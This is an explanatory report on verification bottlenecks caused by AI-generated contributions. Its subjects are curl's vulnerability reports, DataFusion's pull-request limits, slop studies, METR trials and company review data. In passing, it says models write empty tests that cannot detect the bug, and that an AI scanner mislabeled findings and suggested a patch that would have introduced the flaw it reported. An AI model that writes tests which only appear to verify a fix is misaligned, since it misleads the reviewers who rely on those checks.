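Deciding whether a bug counts as a vulnerability also takes time. One reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to give it a CVE number, because an attack would require an unlikely series of conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with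 the team. Stenberg resisted issuing a CVE number because each one creates work for security teams around the world, who must decide whether to update their copies of curl.

The team closed curl to vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing changes they had been neglecting. Paying customers kept their support during the break, which gave companies that depended on curl a reason to sign a contract, but no new company did. The maintainers still carried most of the burden of the checking that others rely on.

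In October the project began to handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg said the main maintainers were overloaded and close to their limit. He did not expect the work per report to shrink, but hoped that more people would share it. The team also raised its standard for what counts as even a minor vulnerability, because AI tools kept finding strange combinations of options that real users were unlikely to try.

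### Too much work, or too hard?

The maintainers can usually tell good reports from bad ones. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, to find the most serious curl flaw in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The report included a complete working demonstration, and the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours. The project's own reviews and tests had missed it, which fits Leike's point that a bug is easier to judge than to find.

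On November 5, the scanner's operators emailed the project a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers worked through them over the following days.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were correctly labeled, and all five were minor. One finding was completely wrong, and the scanner's suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team caught this error. By the time Stenberg wrote about the findings, the team had assessed all 45, but eleven of the bugs were still unfixed. Nobody had yet analyzed another 23 ordinary bugs, which were separate from the 45.

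The problem looks much more like a shortage of time than of ability to check the reports. Stenberg asks companies to pay for more developers, and Tarreau says the kernel team had to bring in more maintainers. AI-written reports also take longer to read because they now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, so Stenberg wants a person to write the first paragraph.

The evidence is weaker on how often the team misjudges a report. Nobody has measured its detection rate, and a real flaw that it dismissed might never be discovered. Its patches are not always complete either, and after each release researchers run AI tools over the new fixes to look for anything missed. curl is also a favorable case for checking, because a reproducer either triggers the flaw or doesn't, and the people judging it have known the code for years.

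### Whether the reports will run out

Tarreau has suggested that the surge in reports may be temporary. In a March 2026 comment, quoted by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*, he suspects that people are reporting bugs faster than programmers write them, in which case "we could in fact be purging a long backlog". Checking reports would then take a lot of work for a while, and less once the old bugs were gone.

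curl's history gives this some support. Of the 206 vulnerabilities known by the end of June 2026, 101 were present in a single release from before 2016. That total includes many flaws found long before the current tools, but it does suggest that curl's bugs tend to be old, and a stock of old bugs can run down. Stenberg has mentioned a possible parallel with fuzzing, the automatic testing of programs with random input, where the number of new findings eventually levels off.

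Security reports showed little sign of leveling off in 2026. After *High-Quality Chaos* appeared in April, several days passed without any reports, but by late May there was more than one a day again. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, says that each new AI analyzer run on curl had found dozens or hundreds of issues, so the known backlog grows whenever the tools improve. By late 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. In October, Stenberg saw no end to the reports and expected no decrease for several months.

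The findings may lose value before their number falls. Most of the 2026 vulnerabilities had low or medium severity, and Stenberg was considering leaving the scanning program if it kept sending such trivial ones. If the serious flaws run out while the tools keep searching, the team will spend a growing share of its checking on reports that hardly matter.

The backlog also shrinks only if programmers add fewer new bugs than they remove. The reader who quoted Tarreau argued that projects should therefore examine new code with AI before they merge it. In addition to human reviewers, curl already has AI reviewers that comment on its pull requests, and Stenberg says that "our merges would be worse without them".

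## Pull requests to Apache DataFusion and other open-source projects

The maintainers of curl can test most vulnerability reports by running an example. Reviewing a pull request takes more judgment, because a change can work correctly and still be one the maintainers don't want. Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine that other programs use to search and analyze data, received so many pull requests in 2026 that its maintainers changed how they review them.

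*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, by DataFusion maintainer Andrew Lamb, describes a surge in pull requests (Lamb, 2026). DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours, an average of less than 15 minutes each. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within a month. Lamb concludes that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to AI agents, and that hardly anyone had read the results before submitting them.

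Lamb used to review newcomers' work first, because the project was short of programmers and teaching a newcomer was an investment in the community (*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb, 2026). By October the project had far more code than it could review. Contributors often answered his comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI replies, so neither he nor they learned much. Long-standing contributors sometimes waited weeks for a review, although Lamb attributes part of the delay to his own habit of starting too many things at once.

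In a January 2026 email signed Andrew, he had already written that reviewers work more efficiently when they use the AI tools directly. An outsider's patch used to save the maintainers hours of programming. If a model can write the same patch in minutes, the outsider saves them only those minutes, and they still have to check the patch.

### What DataFusion now asks of authors

Contributors without write access (the right to change the project's code directly) may now have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. They therefore have to decide which of their changes matter most, a job they used to leave to the maintainers. A weak request now takes up a slot that its author could use for a better one. But a rejection frees the slot at once, so the limit alone doesn't stop someone who keeps sending bad requests.

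The maintainers have also become quicker to close pull requests. A script finds prolific authors who are probably putting little effort into each request. If such an author ignores the review comments or answers with raw output from an agent, the maintainers close the request. Lamb had been reluctant to do this until he decided that these contributors were "effectively stealing my attention". An author who wants a change merged must now spend time on the conversation too. Someone who spent a minute on a prompt loses little when the maintainers close the request, so the main benefit of closing it is that reviewers save time.

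Another change affects where tests run. The Apache Software Foundation, DataFusion's parent organization, used to have practically unlimited capacity on GitHub's automatic testing service, and the project ran every contributor's tests there. In the fall, tests sometimes waited more than seven hours to start. They now run in each contributor's own copy of the project, using that person's capacity, and the wait is back to minutes. The foundation has little money to spend on such problems. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) puts the foundation's 2024 income at about $2.4 million, less than 1 percent of the Linux Foundation's.

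A version of DataFusion's AI policy that Lamb discussed on GitHub as alamb asks authors to understand the core ideas of a pull request from end to end and to defend its design during review. The most demanding change is that Lamb now holds authors to this more often. In one case he asked an author to read the long comments in the code and put them in their own words. After a few rounds, the pull request had shrunk from 1,526 added lines to 1,164.

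Another author submitted more than 1,200 lines of code and tests for a change in behavior that was hard to verify. Lamb asked for something clearer, and DataFusion merged a 191-line version that made the new behavior easy to see. If reading time is proportional to length, this cut the time needed to check the change by about five-sixths. The actual saving was probably smaller because Lamb had already spent time on the long version, which the author could have prevented by shortening it before submitting. The time needed to check a change therefore depends partly on how much work the author does to make it easy to check, and a model's first attempt may be much harder to read than it needs to be.

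Short patches can be hard to judge too. Several people sent DataFusion fixes for subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Each fix added a special case for some new query and opened up bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and are working on a design that handles the general case. A reviewer who saw only one of these fixes could easily have approved it, and spending more hours on it might not have helped. This is the clearest sign in Lamb's account that reviewers' ability, as well as their time, limits checking.

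Lamb also reviews pull requests that somebody else has approved, because some maintainers seem to rely solely on a coding agent's assessment when they approve changes. He finds that AI-written code is often "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has. He adds that human programmers often make the same mistakes.

### How common the problem is

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename a pull request when they reject it, so the search covered titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and labels such as "ai-pr" and "rejected ai". Raskin read all 1,959 matches and removed 173 false positives, leaving 1,786 pull requests.

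These came from 76 of the 10,000 projects. Half of the 76 had fewer than five each, while two popular programming libraries, Click and Hugging Face's Transformers, together had 42 percent of the total. The monthly number rose from 50 in October 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed near that level through July.

Maintainers merged 11 of the flagged requests, or 0.6 percent. For comparison, Raskin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 291 projects, which merged 84.73 percent of their pull requests. Maintainers mostly applied the label to work they were rejecting anyway, which makes the comparison less informative.

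Most flagged requests were surprisingly small. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, and the median in the older study was also two files. Maintainers closed half of the unmerged flagged requests within about six and a half hours. Some AI-written patches are much larger. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a timeline of trouble in open source, includes a 13,000-line patch that the maintainers of the OCaml programming language rejected in November 2025.

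Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each request. Some requests had more than one reason.

| Reason given by maintainers | Requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Pointless | 92 |
| Duplicated another request | 76 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |

Few of these reasons required anyone to find a subtle bug. The maintainers apparently recognized most of the slop quickly, and the burden came from having to do so repeatedly.

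The count of 1,786 is a minimum, because many maintainers close bad requests without labeling them or label them with other words. DataFusion's label for suspicious submitters, for example, is "Prolific Author", which the search would not have matched. Authors and maintainers also delete some requests. Most importantly, the search could find only slop that a maintainer had recognized, not bad patches that looked fine and got merged, so the study can't show what share of bad patches maintainers catch.

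In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) measured overall activity in 294 widely used projects, without relying on labels. They used figures from 2023 and 2024 to estimate 2025 activity if nothing had changed, then compared the estimate with what happened. There were 6.8 percent more pull requests than expected, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects, which is fewer than two per project. The share that maintainers merged was about 1 percent lower than expected.

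The change was much larger for people who had contributed to a project only once. Their merge rate was 18 percent lower than expected, or roughly two in five instead of one in two. But they sent only about 25 of the 520 extra requests a week. The rest came from repeat contributors, who might be prolific accounts like those at DataFusion or regular programmers who now get more done. Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI and had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed. Their data also end before the surge at DataFusion.

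A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests a larger problem. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was "low quality or AI-generated", and close to one in three at projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The figures are impressions, and the category includes good AI-written code. Still, maintainers of the larger projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality, even though large projects would seem to have more people to share the work.

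The averages through 2025 therefore show a modest change. Evidence of a severe change comes mainly from individual projects in 2026, most of them popular.

### Why people send them

Many maintainers suspect that contributors want something to show employers. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026), a maintainer describes successful contributions as "a kind of currency". GitHub displays contributors' pictures on project pages and a graph of daily activity on each person's profile, and recruiters look at both. Someone can now ask a model to pick a project, find a problem in it and submit a fix, without using the software.

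Neil received three pull requests from someone who had been almost inactive on GitHub since 2018. All three corrected spelling and grammar in comments, and all the corrections were right. Neil closed them without comment, not wanting to encourage busywork or turn the contributor list into a reward for asking a model to fix typos. The changes were easy to check, so neither the cost of checking nor an inability to check explains why Neil rejected them.

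In the economic model, a contributor with this motive gets the value V from a visible contribution even if the project gets almost nothing, and bears little of the harm if the code is wrong. But none of these studies asked the senders of flagged requests why they sent them. Lamb believes most of them mean well, because "find and fix bugs in open source projects" sounds like a helpful prompt. If he is right, clear rules might deter many of them. People who want a fuller profile would be more likely to stop if bad contributions no longer improved it.

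### Reviewer time as a commons

In Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, but overgrazing harms everyone who uses it, and together the herders ruin the land. Baltes and colleagues argue that AI slop depletes reviewers' time and expertise in the same way.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzes 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News discussions found by searching for the phrase "ai slop". One reviewer complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Because of how the discussions were found, the posts show what annoyed developers complain about, but not how often it happens.

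The comparison fits the incentives well, but Hardin's herders all have the right to use the pasture, while maintainers can close a project to outsiders whenever they like. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that tldraw and Flue, two projects popular with AI developers, no longer accept outside pull requests. The more likely result may be closed projects, with reviewers who are less tired and fewer people who can join them.

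Baltes and colleagues base their proposed remedies for software projects on eight principles from Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that preserved shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules. Contributors would fill in a form stating which AI tools they used, which parts they checked by hand and how they tested the change. A correction to the documentation would need only a short description, while a change to login code would need tests and a detailed explanation. If a reviewer still had doubts, the contributor would have to walk them through the code. Contributors who repeatedly broke the rules would lose privileges, with a right of appeal.

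Baltes and colleagues suggest automating some of the checking. A fix usually comes with a test that is supposed to detect the bug, so they propose running this test on the old code, where it should fail. If it passes there too, it can't detect the bug. This would take no reviewer time and would catch some of the empty tests that models write. Another proposal is for employers to set aside working hours for review and give people credit for it.

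Nobody has yet measured whether the whole set of rules works, and Baltes and colleagues ask projects to record review effort and defects before and after adopting it. Many projects already have some of these rules. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to read all AI-written code themselves and to be confident that a review is a good use of "scarce maintainer time". The *AI Contribution Policy* of another Apache project calls for the exact test commands and their results. Icechunk, a data-storage project, gives "I pointed an agent at the issue and here are the changes" as an example of an unacceptable pull request description.

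Outright bans are less common. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites a website that tracks the AI policies of 221 large or widely used projects, of which 24 ban AI-generated contributions. About one in ten projects in the Linux Foundation survey also had a ban. About a third formally allowed AI-assisted work, and the rest had no written policy or were still working on one.

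Disclosure rules are hard to enforce. Only 14 percent of the authors in Raskin and colleagues' sample said at the outset that they had used AI, and about one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation survey never mention it. Requiring test results should work better, because a reviewer can check them by running the same command.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would be likely to adopt. Some of the answers were:

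| Measure | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% |
| Closing requests with obvious warning signs, without review | 71% |
| Checking that authors understand their changes | 67% |
| Requiring authors to disclose AI use | 63% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Requiring verified identity or an endorsement | 39% |
| Getting more people to sort and review requests | 34% |

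Adding reviewers was the least popular measure, although it is the obvious remedy for a shortage of reviewing time. Afroz and colleagues note that it depends on finding people with the time, expertise and willingness to review. Similarly, Apache DataFusion's guide for contributors calls review bandwidth the project's most limited resource and encourages the whole community to help. Stricter tests, the most popular measure, need no new volunteers. At curl, for example, nobody spends time on a pull request until it has passed about 200 automatic checks.

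### When the patches are good

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, has had a better experience. He estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he recalls that the early AI fixes he found in other people's copies of the project treated symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, he says, AI fixes have gone from flat-out wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

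He is grateful for them. Users used to send bug reports, which he fixed when he had a free evening, and now they send a patch as well. Even if the patch needs work, he learns from it that somebody ran into a real problem. Before reading a patch closely, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it. He says they regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. If the author stops responding, he finishes the work himself.

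The two maintainers may disagree less than they seem to. De Icaza's contributors are mostly people who use SwiftTerm and want it to work, while Lamb complains about people who may never have used DataFusion. Lamb now prioritizes pull requests from users, because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to keep improving them until they are right. De Icaza also acknowledges that his approach would be hard to scale in a large project whose few core maintainers already have too much to do.

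De Icaza's account weakens the idea that AI contributions are inherently a burden. If the contributor is a user who would bear some of the damage from a bad fix, and an AI reviewer does the first round of checking, the maintainer may benefit overall. But de Icaza hasn't measured how many errors his AI reviewers miss, and Baltes and colleagues warn that reviewers must verify every comment such a tool makes. In the Linux Foundation survey, people who used AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40 percent. A cut of that size would let a team handle about two-thirds more requests, but the team would still fall behind if the number of requests grew by more than that.

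Some projects have concluded that they don't need code from outsiders. MacManus describes how Vercel, a web-software company, used agents to tackle a backlog of more than 1,000 issues and almost 800 pull requests in its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. In the systems that MacManus calls "software factories", agents typically reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge it. Users' bug reports are still valuable in these systems, even when their patches aren't.

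Judging patches by how people wrote them can also keep tested fixes from users. De Icaza's team has 60 to 80 improvements to the game engine Godot, which it has tested in its own copy. As a trial, he submitted one small bug fix and disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected it under its guidelines. The team now keeps its fixes to itself, so other Godot users don't get them. De Icaza argues that such rules penalize honest people and encourage others to keep quiet about AI. He would ask instead whether the contributor understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it.

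### What filtering does to newcomers

Checking a contributor's history takes seconds, while checking the code can take hours. Lamb now puts users first, then gives priority to past contributors, to changes someone else has approved, and to accounts more than a year old that have worked on other projects. He admits that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for newcomers, who need a record to get a review but can't build one without reviews. He is confident that motivated people will find a way.

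Afroz and colleagues are more worried. Projects lose maintainers over time, and replacing them from among their contributors takes years. A project that turns newcomers away may look healthy for a long time before it runs short of maintainers. This would eventually make verification harder, because fewer people would know the code well enough to review it.

Lamb says that students no longer need overworked maintainers to teach them programming, because AI tools can do it. That may be true, but it doesn't solve the recruitment problem, since people who learn elsewhere don't necessarily join the project. On the other hand, a newcomer gains little from an open project whose maintainers are too busy to answer. One-time contributors' merge rate fell in 2025, and the data don't show whether their patches got worse, reviewers became less patient, or both.

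Afroz and colleagues suggest asking newcomers why a change is necessary, how it works and which alternatives failed. Someone who has worked on the problem can answer easily, while someone who sends hundreds of pull requests probably won't bother. This would work only as long as agents can't give convincing answers, and Afroz and colleagues say it is an open question how quickly agents will learn to do so.

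A contributor's history is also weak evidence that the code is safe. Chiang points out that two attacks on open-source software, the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the Shai-Hulud worm, spread through releases from trusted developer accounts. A contributor with a good record is more likely to answer review comments, but reviewers still have to check the code.

### GitHub's limits on pull requests

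DataFusion's three-request rule uses a feature that GitHub introduced in June 2026. The feature lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each person without write access can have open, and exempt a list of trusted people (GitHub, 2026). Requests opened by an AI agent count toward the limit of the person using it. In August, GitHub extended the feature so that an organization can set one limit for all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Since October, projects have also been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough requests merged.

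GitHub expects the limit to make contributors choose their best work before a maintainer sees it. Its evidence consists of testimonials in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project says, "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, says the limit keeps outside contributions at a level his team can handle. Such reports matter when morale is part of the problem, but GitHub chose whom to quote and gives no figures for review time, merge rates or defects.

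The number of open requests at DataFusion was still rising on December 1, after the project introduced its limit, and Lamb didn't expect that to change. It might have risen faster without the limit, but a limit on each person can't do much about a tripling in the number of new people. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 1,074 authors sent the 1,786 flagged requests, and the median author sent one, so a limit of three would not have affected most of them. It would have held back the few who sent many, including one who sent 52, if they had sent them all to the same project. Someone who sends one request to each of several hundred projects never reaches the limit in any of them, and GitHub says it is still exploring ways to catch this.

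## Programmers who check AI code in paid work

A company pays both the programmer who generates the code and the colleague who checks it, and it bears much of the damage when bad code reaches customers. Its borne share is therefore far higher than that of a stranger who sends a patch to a volunteer project such as DataFusion, which has little control over who sends it code. If checking is expensive, the company can use AI less, wait longer for reviews, or let its reviewers approve code they have hardly read.

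### METR's trials

In early 2025, AI made a group of experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks from large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

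Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

METR recorded the developers' screens and labeled what they were doing in 84 hours of usable video. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and reading the results. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions, so much of what they read was of no use to them. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9 percent is about 11 minutes. Checking therefore took substantial time, but it was probably not the only reason for the 19-minute slowdown.

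These developers were also unusually fast without AI. In the economic model, using AI and checking its output is worthwhile only when g + v is less than ph, and h is small for someone who has known a project for years. AI slowed the developers most on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues contrast their trial with an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which AI made developers 56 percent faster. Developers in that experiment wrote a simple web server that had to pass automatic tests they could see, so checking took almost no effort.

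The developers worked more slowly with AI, but their pull requests were similar in quality to those they made without it, and they spent about as long on changes after review.

The 19 percent figure is now out of date. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI among ten developers from the first trial, and 4 percent less among 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with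 AI and twenty without.

The experiment was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

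Some of these developers turned down paid work rather than give up AI, which is good evidence that the effort of checking AI code did not stop these developers from using it.

It is harder to say how much faster AI makes developers now. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in the first trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

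For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. This suggests that the tools are still improving quickly, but because everyone used AI, the study doesn't compare either model with working by hand. Checking whether a script runs faster is also fairly easy, so the gain may be smaller for work that is harder to check.

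### More code, longer reviews

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside companies. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover code, task lists and calendars at several hundred companies. Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to check that it revealed no confidential information.

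The companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at companies that had just adopted it with changes at those that had not. The comparison works if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. It would mislead if, for example, companies tended to buy AI agents just as they started work on a big new product.

The paper's August version covers 718 companies. After a company adopted AI agents, its programmers added 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. A November version, with newer data from 655 companies, has larger effects. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these figures from it:

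| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Duration of the review itself | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Companies have evidently moved people from writing code to checking it, but not enough to keep the review queue from growing. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output levels off about 58 percent higher by 2031 if review stays as slow as it is, but rises by 341 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. Five years is a long time to extrapolate, but in their model slow review prevents most of the possible gain.

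Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. In 83 percent of cases, the reviewer already knew the code, and a new employee would need time to learn it. A company that is short of review time can get more only by taking the few people who already know the code off other work or by training others.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds a similar pattern. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra AI would be useless without extra human effort.

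For a rough idea of what 0.25 means, suppose that AI effort A and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1. The standard formula for output is then

Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

If AI effort doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If AI effort grows without limit, output rises by at most 26 percent. This maximum depends on the weights used, and it would change if AI took over some of the human steps.

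Review is only one of those steps, since people also have to prepare and launch the product. Some companies may also release less than they could because few people want more apps. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage.

### Whether reviewers check less carefully

Reviews could take longer because reviewers are being thorough, or because they are overwhelmed and about to start approving code unread. Woodruff published an essay arguing that most teams rubber-stamp AI code, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version the next day. Bug reports had not increased, and reviewers were leaving more comments. Review labor had also grown slightly faster than the number of pull requests, which would be surprising if reviewers were skimming.

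Woodruff still cautions that companies that pay to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports doesn't measure outages. An engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code. The engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve such code.

Faros AI, which also sells analytics to engineering teams, has more alarming data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, published in March 2026 and summarized by Osmani. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review became more than five times as long, and the average pull request grew by 51 percent. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31 percent. Teams with mature engineering practices did no better than the rest.

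Both datasets show much slower reviews, but they differ on whether more errors get through. This may be partly because incidents and bug reports are different things. Teams that increased their use of AI may also have changed in other ways, such as taking on more work. The rise in unreviewed merges is hard to interpret without the starting level. If 3 percent of merges previously skipped review, a 31 percent rise would make it about 4 percent. Chen and Stratton's comparison is the more careful of the two, and Faros has a commercial interest in showing companies that they need to monitor their teams.

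Programmers report a smaller effect than either dataset shows. In the survey behind LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29 percent said that reviews took longer with AI, 24 percent said that AI saved time and 47 percent saw no change. Among those who still had a person review every line of AI code, 38 percent were spending more time on review. The measured figures deserve more weight because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own time.

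Some of the extra time may be needed because AI code is harder to check, rather than because there is more of it. Pete Hodgson of Tribe AI told LeadDev that bugs in AI code are harder to find "because everything looks so thorough and professional." CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, studied 470 open-source pull requests in December 2025 and counted an average of 10.8 issues in the AI-assisted ones and 6.5 in those that people wrote alone. The models have improved since then, and CodeRabbit benefits if customers worry about AI code. But if Hodgson is right, a reviewer who spends the same time on each change will miss more bugs than before.

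Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, already requires a person to review every change in order to comply with SOC 2, a security standard for companies that hold customers' data. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) reports that Honeycomb had about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier but only 40 percent more engineers, which works out to about 43 percent more pull requests per engineer. The backlog was growing. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the company, said that if you review code all day, "you will become tired and start stamping". If reviewers did this, they would catch fewer problems, but an auditor who counted approvals would see no difference.

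### Distrust without checking

Many programmers don't fully trust AI code but still don't always check it. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells software that analyzes code. In the survey, 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). At most 4 percent fully trusted the code and 52 percent did not always check it, so at least 48 percent sometimes committed it unchecked without fully trusting it.

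That isn't necessarily careless. Someone who thinks 99 percent of outputs are right does not fully trust them, but in the earlier example should still skip any check that takes more than 13 minutes. A developer can also commit code first and test it later. It would be more worrying if the developer left errors for the reviewer to find while the reviewer assumed the developer had already checked.

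### Who gets credit for checking

A company can bear nearly all the damage from bad code while its programmers bear hardly any. Suppose a programmer could save two colleagues an hour of review each by spending an hour testing and shortening an AI-written change. The company would gain an hour overall, but if it judges programmers by how many changes they merge, the programmer would get nothing for the extra work.

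The reviewer's incentives can be just as bad. A careful review takes time from the reviewer's own changes, and the author gets credit for the corrected code. If the reviewer approves a bad change, months may pass before anyone finds the error, and the reviewer shares the blame with the author.

Judging programmers by how much code they produce makes this worse when AI inflates the amount. Osmani cites data from GitClear, another analytics company, in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users. Compared with their own output a year earlier, the daily users were only about 12 percent more productive, and GitClear thinks even some of that gain reflects stronger developers choosing to use AI. A manager who rewarded the amount of code would mostly be rewarding programmers for giving other people more to read.

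At &above, an AI company, a project used to have three or four open pull requests at a time and now has more than 20. Josh King, the company's chief technology officer, told LeadDev that review is about half of a developer's job, although developers still think of themselves as people who write code. Managers who see developers the same way may not reward them for reviewing.

Honeycomb has tried having several engineers guide the AI together in one room. Each is both author and reviewer, so nobody can leave the checking to a colleague, and the arrangement satisfies the company's review rule. But it takes up several people's time at once, and Honeycomb has found that it works best for new projects.

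Companies can change these incentives more easily than open-source projects, because they decide what authors and reviewers get paid for. The increase in review labor suggests that many companies have at least told people to review more. But none of these studies varied how companies reward reviewers, so we don't know how much of the delay better rewards would remove.

### AI reviewers

Many companies now have a language model review code as well. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79 percent of the companies had adopted an AI review tool, though people still did most of the reviewing. In LeadDev's survey, 28 percent of respondents used one, up from 17 percent in 2025. The share of respondents can be lower than the share of companies because only some of a company's programmers may use its tool. GitHub says that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that an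 agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site.

Companies that sell AI code review tools, or measure their effects, report good results. In *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*, Ng reports 39 percent fewer requests for changes and 20 percent fewer bugs per developer. Fewer requests for changes could mean that the code was better, or that human reviewers were less careful because the AI had already reviewed it. The developers who used the tool also wrote much smaller pull requests than those who didn't, and small changes are easier to get right.

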